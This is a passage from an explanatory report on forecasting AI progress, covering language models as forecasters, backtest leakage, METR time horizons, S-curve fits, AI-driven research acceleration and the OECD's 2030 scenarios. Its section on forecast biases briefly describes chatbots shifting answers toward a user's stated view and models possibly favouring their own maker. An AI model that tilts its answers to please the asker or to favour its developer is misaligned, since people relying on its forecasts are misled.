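Again, the models predicted direction better than size. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81% of the variation on one task and 2% on another. More reasoning improved the three best models' predictions, raising Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest.

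Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates large changes. When the real change was 2 units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. But this comparison, like CUSP's, starts from the outcome, and large outcomes usually include some luck that nobody could have predicted. Someone using a forecast has only the prediction to start from, so they need the slope of outcome on prediction. This is R² divided by the published slope, or 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the real change averaged about 0.8. For the other four models, the figure is between 0.6 and 0.7. Their predictions were too large, so enlarging them to correct for underestimation would make them worse.

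### Why good news forecasters may still misjudge rates

Language models have become very good at general forecasting. Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with bots, which are programs built around language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie between the two on questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The spring result was similarly close, but a year before that the professionals had won by 20 points. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026).

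The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate comparison called ForecastBench. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. In October 2025 the best language model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

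The tie on Metaculus is better evidence than the win in the Cup, because bold guesses improve the chance of winning a contest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) explains that many outcomes depend on one shared event, such as an election. A forecaster who assumes one result and answers every question to match will do either very well or very badly, and may beat careful rivals. Results on AI benchmarks also share causes, so an assessor who had bet on reasoning models in 2024 would have looked skilled in several domains because of one correct guess.

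This skill may not carry over to forecasting rates of progress over several years. Most things don't change much in three months, so a question about that period often has a default answer, and recent news may settle part of it. Neither default answers nor recent news helps much in forecasting a rate of progress to 2030. Bot builders also see results within weeks, which lets them find and correct mistakes, but they would have to wait five years to check a five-year forecast.

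The benchmark questions also cover different subjects from questions about AI progress. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflicts and only 259 concerned science and technology. Some forecasting questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and a bot that finds the market's odds can match the crowd by copying them. There may be no well-informed crowd to copy for questions about the rate of progress in robot manipulation.

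None of this proves that the best bots would be poor at projecting rates, because most of CUSP's models are much older than the bots that tied with professionals, and those bots also used search tools and other software. A good bot may well predict next quarter's benchmark scores accurately, but its accuracy over several years is unknown.

### Six ways a model's forecast can be biased

Even a capable model can give a biased answer because of its training or its prompt. Researchers have measured only some of these biases in forecasts of AI progress.

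| Risk | Likely effect | Evidence for progress forecasts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale knowledge | Current level too low | Inferred | Supply recent, dated scores |
| Anchoring on published forecasts | Answer too close to the published figure | Inferred | Ask with and without the figure |
| Sensitivity to wording | Either direction | Partly measured | Use several wordings, including a reversed one |
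| Overconfidence | Range too narrow | Measured, but probably exaggerated | Widen ranges to fit past errors |
| Agreement with the asker | Answer too close to the asker's view | Inferred | Keep the prompt neutral |
| Favouring its own family or maker | Related systems rated too high | Not found in one related test | Remove names; use models from several makers |

Outdated training data matters most where progress is fastest. If time horizons double every 131 days, a model whose training data ends six months ago will underestimate the current horizon by a factor of 2.6. CUSP doesn't isolate this effect. GPT-4o's predicted dates had the largest average error and Llama 3.3's had the smallest, even though the two models' cutoffs are only two months apart.

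Giving a model news to read can introduce errors. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions from prediction markets, with and without up to ten news extracts. In finance, the news improved three models' accuracy by at least four points and GPT-4.1's by 28. In technology, it lowered three models' accuracy by 8 to 16 points and left GPT-5's unchanged. Each category had only 25 questions, so 16 points is four questions, but the models' explanations show how the news misled them. One model had correctly predicted that an academic programme called MATS would open applications in March. After reading the extracts, it mistook MATS for the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its answer. A short table of checked scores is less likely to mislead a model than a large set of search results.

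Published forecasts could bias a model's answer in either direction. Experts' past forecasts of AI benchmarks have more often been too low than too high, so a model that copies them will probably expect too little progress. Company leaders' predictions would raise its estimate. Karkar and Chopra saw a similar effect when a model forecast whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150%. It gave the correct answer, no, with 85% confidence, then switched to yes after reading headlines that called such a rise likely. An announcement of a forthcoming AI model could have the same effect on a forecast of progress.

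Llama 3.3 answered yes to more than 90% of CUSP's questions about whether an advance would happen, regardless of the correct answer, while GPT-OSS-20B answered yes to about 20%. An assessor can check whether a question's wording biases a model toward yes or no by asking it for the probability that a score will reach 80% and, in a separate run, the probability that it will stay below 80%. The two should add up to 100%.

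CUSP also found that, on those same questions, GPT-5.4 was 70% confident on average and right 50% of the time. The altered versions exaggerate this gap. A model that gives a real result and its altered version a 30% chance each will say no to both with 70% confidence, and one of those answers must be wrong. On questions about how advances would happen, GPT-5.4's confidence of 85% was close to its accuracy of 82%.

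If a model's past ranges have been too narrow, an assessor can widen the new ones. Suppose its 80% ranges have contained the outcome only half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations each way and a 50% range extends 0.67, so the new ranges should be about 1.9 times as wide as the model makes them.

Chatbots often shift their answers towards a view the user has expressed, but no study published by December 2026 seems to have measured this for forecasts of AI progress. A prompt that begins "given how fast AI is improving" may get a higher projected rate than one that mentions a slowdown. An assessor can measure the effect by comparing the answers to both prompts with the answer to a neutral one.

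Some studies have found that models rate their own writing too highly, though part of the effect disappears after allowing for quality. Bansal and colleagues looked for the same bias in predictions about experiments by comparing each model's optimism about its own ideas with the other four models' optimism about the same ideas. The average difference was 0.01 units, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08. This result is reassuring, but the prompts contained the idea and the code without naming the author, so the test can't show whether Claude would favour Anthropic, or GPT would favour OpenAI, in a forecast that named the companies.

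### When a backtest leaks the answer

Testing a model on past progress could reveal these biases, but its training data may include the results, which would make its forecasts look more accurate than they are. If the model recalls the correct answer to one question in five and its average error on the rest is 15 points, the test will show an average error of 12. The model might also seem to have predicted a sudden jump, such as the gains from reasoning models, which could lead an assessor to trust it to predict the next one.

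CUSP shows how much access to published results can raise a model's score. On a sample of advances from after GPT-5.4's cutoff, the model's date score was 0.24 without search, 0.31 when it could search only older material, and 0.75 with unrestricted search, which could find those results.

Testing a model only on events after its stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that it has no knowledge of them. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly said that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met on 15 November. They acknowledge that it may have guessed, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. They recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work reliably.

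Search tools leak later information in less obvious ways. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages by what people consider important now. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Park and colleagues found that GPT-5's built-in web search made about 70% of the papers containing the answers identifiable, so they switched to a search tool that excluded those papers.

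The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. A backtest run in 2025 might include an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an answer already known in 2025 must be no. Similarly, if a set of settled questions in 2026 includes whether AI will pass some test by 2030, the answer is probably yes. A model that uses this clue will look like a good forecaster, while one that doesn't will look too cautious, as in CUSP. The remedy is to include only questions that could have resolved either way by the time of the test.

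Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, combine several protections:

1. They use only questions for which the forecast date falls on or after the model's cutoff and before the outcome.
2. The search tool returns only pages dated no later than the forecast date, and the model can't change that limit.
3. A second language model checks each search result for later information before the forecasting model sees it. It never sees the question or the answer.

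In an audit, Ma and colleagues found that leaks remained in 1.37% of search results. A model can receive up to 20 results per question, so if the leaks were spread evenly, about a quarter of attempts that received all 20 would include at least one. Leaks probably cluster on a few questions, which would make the true share smaller. Their forecast date is also only a day before the outcome, and projecting a rate of progress over several years would require a much earlier one.

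The cleanest way to rule out leaked answers is to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Park and colleagues came close to this by having GPT-5 predict 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. Its average error was 15.0 points, almost the same as on older papers, so leaked answers probably don't explain its accuracy on those.

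## Deciding whether the rate will stay constant

Projecting a measured rate forward relies on the constant-rate assumption that the rate will stay the same on the chosen scale. As with test scores, whether a rate is constant depends on the scale. If the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, it grows at a constant 1.7 doublings a year, but its growth in hours accelerates, because the first doubling adds one hour and the tenth adds 512.

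Like other critics of capability scales, Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that nobody can settle whether AI itself is accelerating. A projection depends on the narrower question of whether the doubling time of one measure will stay the same until AI reaches the threshold.

Even the answer to that narrower question has a large effect on the projection. Over 24 months, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 2^(24/7), or about 11, while a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 2^6, or 64. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From there, the horizon would reach about three 40-hour weeks by February 2028 with a seven-month doubling time, and 19 weeks with a four-month one.

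The doubling time could also keep shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so that the second takes 6.3 months and the third 5.7. The total time for all the doublings is then

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

The first ten doublings take about 46 months and the first twenty about 61. Infinitely many more would have to fit into the next eight or nine months.

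No real trend can do this forever. The fortieth doubling would take three and a half days, while METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and developers need far longer to train one. The horizon would also have passed 500 million working years by then, and nobody could write test tasks that long. But the doubling time could shrink for a while. If the skills needed for a one-year project are nearly enough for a ten-year project, a small gain in ability could lengthen the horizon greatly.

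### Has progress already sped up?

Models released since January 2026 provide a rough test of METR's three doubling times, which are 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, the three rates predict about 7, 8 and 9 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but METR estimated 12 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, they predict about 9, 11 and 15 hours. METR added that model to its chart the same day it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which suggests the model's horizon was around 16 hours or longer.

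Both results fit the fastest rate best, but they are weak evidence. The models came from one company, and the top of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom, while a year of doubling every 89 days instead of every 131 makes the horizon only 2.5 times as long.

METR may also have missed some acceleration because of how it measured the time people take to do its tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the long tasks would have taken the people who did the easy ones longer than METR recorded, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

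Time horizons on a separate machine learning benchmark have grown fast but have not accelerated. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates that they doubled every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. The horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later, 11.8 hours for o3-pro in June 2025 and 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6. Those steps imply doubling times of 5.3, 4.6 and 4.8 months, so the pace was about the same before and after reasoning models arrived.

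Epoch AI's general capability index has a clear break. It has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But the newer trend is linear, so the evidence supports a single increase in the rate, not a continuing one. An assessor who accepts the break should hold the newer rate constant, because a curve drawn through both periods would project further acceleration that hasn't appeared in the index.

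Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's results in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is again a constant rate on a logarithmic scale.

The main evidence for a more recent increase comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR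 estimates that the rate is about twice what it was, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower, because it covers only well-specified tasks, and reasonable alternative analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

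Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had concluded from its index that capability jumped once, with no lasting change in the rate. A doubled rate is plausible for Anthropic, but a factor of 1.4 is a better starting point for an assessor projecting the whole frontier.

The growth of a total can also speed up when the growth of its parts does not. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the combined revenue growth of frontier AI companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the combined rate rose as Anthropic came to make up more of the total.

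Suppose one company earns 90 and triples its revenue every year, while another earns 10 and grows its revenue tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from 100 to 370, then 1,810, then 12,430, so its yearly growth rises from 3.7-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.9-fold even though each company grows at a constant rate. A time horizon averaged in hours over several domains would accelerate in the same way, because the fastest-growing domain would come to dominate the average. An assessor should therefore look for acceleration within each domain.

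### An S-curve that levelled off too soon

Exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They used the 15 frontier models in METR's original data, the latest of them released in November 2025, and fitted the curve

horizon = ceiling / (1 + e^(−(a × release date + b)))

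An S-curve has an inflection point, where growth changes from speeding up to slowing down. The best-fitting S-curve put this point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means a typical error of about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its line to their logarithms. An error of five minutes hardly matters for GPT-5, whose horizon was over two hours, but it is about as long as GPT-4's horizon. Ge and colleagues' fit therefore gives almost all the weight to the latest few models. They acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable. They also tested the curve only on the data they had used to fit it.

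Newer models provide a better test. A curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the ceiling must be roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit, and METR put its horizon at 289 minutes on the same tasks. The interval for that estimate included 200 minutes, but the interval for Opus 4.6 began at 5.3 hours, well above the ceiling.

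METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised the horizons of the 2025 models. Doubling the mid-2025 horizon on the new tasks gives a ceiling of about five hours, still below the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6. The predicted plateau had not happened by May 2026, when an early version of Mythos could complete tasks of 3 hours 6 minutes with 80% reliability, nearly matching the ceiling that the original curve implied for 50% reliability.

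Ge and colleagues also propose a second model, which is harder to dismiss. It multiplies the ability of the base model by a gain from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + weight × reasoning ability)

In this version, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability does so in June 2026. After that, reasoning ability can at most double. METR's new long tasks should eventually show whether time horizons have kept growing beyond that limit.

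The second model helps explain how exponential growth could end. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points first grows exponentially, then slows as each curve flattens, and finally levels off. Growth continues only if new technologies replace the ones whose gains are running out. This is a reason to doubt that any rate will hold for ten years, but the model doesn't predict when the next technology will arrive. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are.

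### How AI could speed up its own progress

Unlike past technologies, AI can help to invent its own replacements. Better models help researchers write code, choose experiments and interpret results, which leads to better models sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this could suddenly raise the pace of research. According to the paper, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. AI's contribution hardly matters while it is small, but once it rivals the human contribution, total research effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

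The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a simple formal model of this feedback:

pace = research productivity at the current capability × (research compute)^ε

Capability, F, runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The exponent ε measures how much extra compute helps. Gan sets it at 0.5, so quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace. Research productivity rises smoothly with capability and is ten times as high at F = 1 as at F = 0.

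Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that half of it goes to capability research. With ε at 0.5, compute growth alone doubles the pace every twelve months. At the start, AI covers 1.235% of the range each month. After t months, the pace is therefore

pace = 0.01235 × 10^F × 2^(t/12)

Adding up the progress from month to month gives

(1 − 10^(−F)) / 2.303 = 0.01235 × (2^(t/12) − 1) / 0.0578

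where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10 and 0.0578 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 12. At F = 0.5, the left side is 0.297 and t is 15.1 months. At F = 1, the left side is 0.391 and t is 18 months. The first half of the range takes about 15 months and the second half about three. By the end, progress is 28 times as fast as at the start, because productivity has risen tenfold and compute growth has multiplied the pace by another 2.8.

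Switching off each part of the model shows how much it contributes:

| Compute grows | AI raises research productivity | First half (months) | Second half (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| Yes | No | 20.9 | 9.2 | 30.1 |
| No | Yes | 24.0 | 7.6 | 31.7 |
| No | No | 40.5 | 40.5 | 81.0 |

In this model, an assessor who measured progress over the first year would find that AI had covered 29% of the range. At that average rate, the rest would take another 29 months, but in the model it takes six.

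These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't predict when anything will happen. Gan took the 18-month total from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the starting pace to match it. The tenfold rise in productivity is also an assumption, and the split between 15 and 3 months depends heavily on it. The halfway point of the range has no independent meaning, because Gan defines the index partly by how productivity grows along it. The model begins only when AI can automate machine learning engineering, so it can't show how strong the feedback is before that point.

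### How strong the feedback is so far

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports internal estimates of how often the company's agents complete, without help, the research tasks they are given. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, a gain of 1.05 in log-odds over seven months. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's tasks, the agents' time horizon doubled about every four months.

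*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. It also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Part of the difference may arise because researchers give harder tasks to better agents, which would hide some of the improvement. But how much AI speeds up AI research depends on how well it does real research tasks, so OpenAI's figures are more relevant than METR's benchmark to the strength of this feedback.

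Besides writing code, researchers need "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

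In Gan's model, getting the same results with 1/2.3 of the compute is equivalent to having 2.3 times as much. With ε at 0.5, progress would be √2.3, or about 1.5, times as fast. The actual gain is probably smaller, because this estimate assumes that a developer's real research resembles the eight tasks and that its own researchers choose experiments no better than the recruited experts did.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

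In response, they moved their forecasts forward. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. They define the term as AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in research taste, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI's effect matched the 1.7 estimate. The median date in those futures was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required an effect of 1.2 in May 2026.

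An outcome that a model gave less than a 4% chance is a good reason to question the model, but also a reason to question the measurement. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times its earlier rate, which METR would not find surprising, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's effect is a factor of about 1.24. A forecast that takes 1.7 as given leaves out that possibility. The methods also provide less independent support than they seem to, because METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecasters' views.

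### What could hold the feedback back

Faster coding helps less if researchers spend much of their time on other work. If AI makes a share s of the research process k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If coding takes up half of research time and AI makes coding ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, research would only be twice as fast.

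METR's Thomas Kwa examines the extreme version of this argument, in which every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. In that case, speeding up coding can raise total output only up to a fixed multiple. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion of the analysis. A commenter in the discussion gives an example of a bottleneck in practice, where AI lets a company test more product ideas at lower cost, but the company finds good ones about as often as before.

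Real bottlenecks are usually less strict. A researcher who can get code with almost no effort may run ten quick experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. AI can also take over some of the other work, which raises s. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly AI will learn the parts of research that it still does badly.

Recent results differ sharply between those parts. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that required writing code to serve models to users. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *TasteVal* provides evidence to the contrary, but its experiments produced measurable results, so a model could learn quickly from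 its mistakes. It is harder to tell whether a new evaluation measures anything important.

The compute available for experiments also limits AI progress. If compute growth slows as AI helps more with research, the two effects could roughly cancel and leave the rate constant. A steady trend therefore doesn't prove that the feedback from AI's help is weak.

### How likely forecasters thought a threefold acceleration was

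In a 2025 pilot survey, run before most of this evidence existed, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

The "three times as fast" threshold is more demanding than it may sound. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in the earlier period, it grew a million-fold over the six years. Repeating that in two years would require 1,000-fold growth a year. The two years must also end before 2029, so they must begin by the end of 2026.

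The forecasters considered several hypothetical test results. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median forecast would rise to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%, removing most of the disagreement. If AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, neither group's forecast would change much, because many participants already expected this by 2027. The effect would be larger if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The expert forecasters would then consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

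Both groups thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements in post-training were the most likely to speed up. This is a reason to watch for new training methods, even if data centre growth stays on trend.

METR warns that the results are only suggestive. Eight experts are too few for a reliable median, and only one of them had a doctorate in computer science. Some participants seemed to interpret the questions differently, and answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

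The choice of baseline also complicates comparisons with later evidence. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast uses a 2024 and 2025 baseline, which includes the first reasoning models, while the survey's baseline ends before they appeared. Since then, the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen 2.3 times as fast as models without reasoning. If each point on the index represents the same proportional increase in effective compute, much of a threefold acceleration had already happened when the forecasters answered. That conversion is uncertain, but an assessor should check which period "three times as fast" is measured against.

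### When to drop the assumption

A constant rate is still a sensible starting point because it has few parameters to get wrong and recent results can test it. Five signs should make an assessor reconsider it:

1. **Repeated misses in one direction.** Three frontier models in a row land above, or below, the 80% range predicted by the trend line. If the errors were independent, chance alone would put three in a row above the range only once in a thousand times. The real odds are higher because the models share the same test.
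2. **The same change on other tasks.** A second measure with different tasks also speeds up or slows down. METR's acceleration since 2024 passes this test on Epoch AI's index but not on WeirdML.
3. **A change in inputs.** Compute growth slows, for example, or a new training method appears. *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to fall back once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute.
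4. **Progress at the weakest stage of research.** AI begins to do well at the tasks that have held research back, such as designing useful evaluations. This matters more than another gain in coding, because the slowest stage increasingly limits the whole process.
5. **No new records on a test that isn't saturated.** The frontier stays still for much longer than the usual gap between records, even though the test has room for higher scores.

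The first two signs show that the rate has changed, while the third and fourth may appear before it changes. The fifth can also mean that testers haven't yet run the newest models, so an assessor should check the release dates first.

The assessor should apply these signs to each domain separately, since AI's help with research won't speed up every domain equally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the largest gains in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive. The bottleneck formula gives rough estimates of these differences. The table below assumes that AI makes part of the research process three times as fast, and its shares are invented for illustration.

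| Domain | Share AI can speed up | Overall speed-up | Limit if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 80% | 2.1 times | 5 times |
| Research that needs human judgement | 50% | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Robotics | 30% | 1.25 times | 1.4 times |

With these shares, a software doubling time of 131 days would fall to 61 days, while the 20-month doubling time that METR found for Tesla's self-driving system would fall only to 16 months. Applying the full 2.1 to a rate measured in late 2026 would double-count any help AI was already giving.

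Assessors have enough evidence about software and machine learning to stop relying on a single constant rate. They could calculate one projection with the 131-day doubling time, a faster one with 89 days or less, and a slower one with the long-run 196 days. A similar approach suits mathematics, where training data is also plentiful.

The assessor should measure the rate of progress on work that depends on judgement separately from the rate on automatically scored tasks before deciding whether it has changed. METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when a program scores it, so faster progress on automatically scored tasks may not mean faster progress on work that depends on judgement.

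An assessor has less reason to expect an early acceleration in physical work. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this figure with rapidly rising scores on software tests. Robots also have to collect much of their experience in real time, so an assessor can keep the measured rate until success rates on real tasks begin to rise faster.

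## Combining the estimates, testing them and reporting the result

After measuring a rate, adjusting it for inputs and collecting opinions from people and language models, an assessor has to combine the results into one projection. The fullest official attempt is the OECD's set of scenarios for 2030, which Hobbs and colleagues published in February 2026 using information up to October 2025.

### The OECD's scenarios for 2030

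The OECD team reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and extended past trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete. They then wrote four scenarios, which a larger OECD expert group reviewed. In each scenario, they scored AI on the OECD's nine capabilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level.

For the trends, they took starting points and doubling times for seven kinds of task from METR. In software, the starting point was 137 minutes, METR's original estimate for GPT-5, and the doubling time was seven months. Each scenario makes a different assumption about what happens next.

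| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software tasks, mid-2030 | Simulated robot arm, mid-2030 | Problem solving score | Physical manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 2 | 2 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 1 hour | 3 | 2 |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | 2 days | 4 | 3 |
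| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Over a month | 5 | 4 |

METR measures working time, but the days in this table are 24 hours long. So 24 days means 576 hours, or more than 14 working weeks of 40 hours, and "a month" means more than 18 such weeks. Anyone who reads a month as four working weeks will understate these projections by a factor of more than four.

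The scores depend more on judgement than on the trends. Tasks for a simulated robot arm had been doubling in length every six months, slightly faster than software tasks. Yet if progress continues, physical manipulation gains only one level by 2030, while problem solving gains two. This is reasonable, because skills that robots learn in simulation often fail in real surroundings, and the experts expected physical abilities to improve more slowly. But Hobbs and colleagues give no weights for the trends and the interviews, so a reader who is more optimistic about robots can't recalculate the scores.

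All four scenarios also assume that the capabilities keep improving at roughly their current speeds relative to one another. This assumption is weak because the scores start from the OECD's ratings for late 2024, and a single set of ratings can't show how fast each capability is improving. Relative speeds can also change quickly, as they did when reasoning models raised AI's performance in mathematics far more than in creative writing. The OECD team added eight variations to address this. In "Digital-Only AI", for example, most cognitive abilities reach level 4 while physical manipulation stays at 2. In "Simple Robots", physical manipulation reaches level 3 even though progress elsewhere has slowed.

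The team assigned no probabilities because they thought the evidence too weak to rule out any of the scenarios. Most of the experts' expectations for 2030 fell between slower and continued progress, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible and had little confidence in their own predictions. Leaving out probabilities reflects this uncertainty honestly, but it also makes the scenarios impossible to score, since they range from a complete halt to superintelligence and almost any outcome would fit one of them.

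### How the OECD's software figures have held up

The individual figures are easier to test, and AI had passed the lowest one for 2030 before the OECD published it. That figure assumes that progress stalls and the length of software tasks AI can complete levels off at 274 minutes, which the table gives as 4 hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on 19 December 2025, more than six weeks before the OECD published its figure.

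A difference of 15 minutes is well within the measurement error, and the test has changed since then. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose to 214 minutes, which would put the plateau at about seven hours. But by April, Claude Mythos Preview had reached around 16 hours or more. The continuing and accelerating scenarios both give only about eight hours for April when they start from 214 minutes in August 2025.

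Part of the problem was the choice of doubling time. In August, two months before the OECD's cut-off, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over the nearly five years to mid-2030, a doubling time of 135 days gives a final task length more than 20 times that given by 210 days.

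Progress could still stall, and the OECD paper mentions the possibility of rapid gains until 2027 followed by a plateau. But a stall would now start from a much higher level, so anyone using the scenarios should restart all four curves from the latest measurements.

### A worked projection for two domains

An assessor can avoid some of these problems by stating every number and weight. The example below does this for software and physical manipulation. The current levels, the measured software rate and the experts' software rate come from evidence described earlier. The other inputs are invented to show the method, so the results are not forecasts.

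| Step | Software | Physical manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One doubling of METR's 50% time horizon | One unit of log-odds of success |
| Current level | 16 hours (April 2026) | 12% of household tasks |
| Threshold | 160 hours (four working weeks) | 50% of household tasks |
| Distance | 3.32 doublings | 2 units |
| Measured rate per year | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Rate after adjusting for inputs | 2.5 | 0.5 |
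| Human experts' rate | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Language models' rate | 3.0 | 0.8 |
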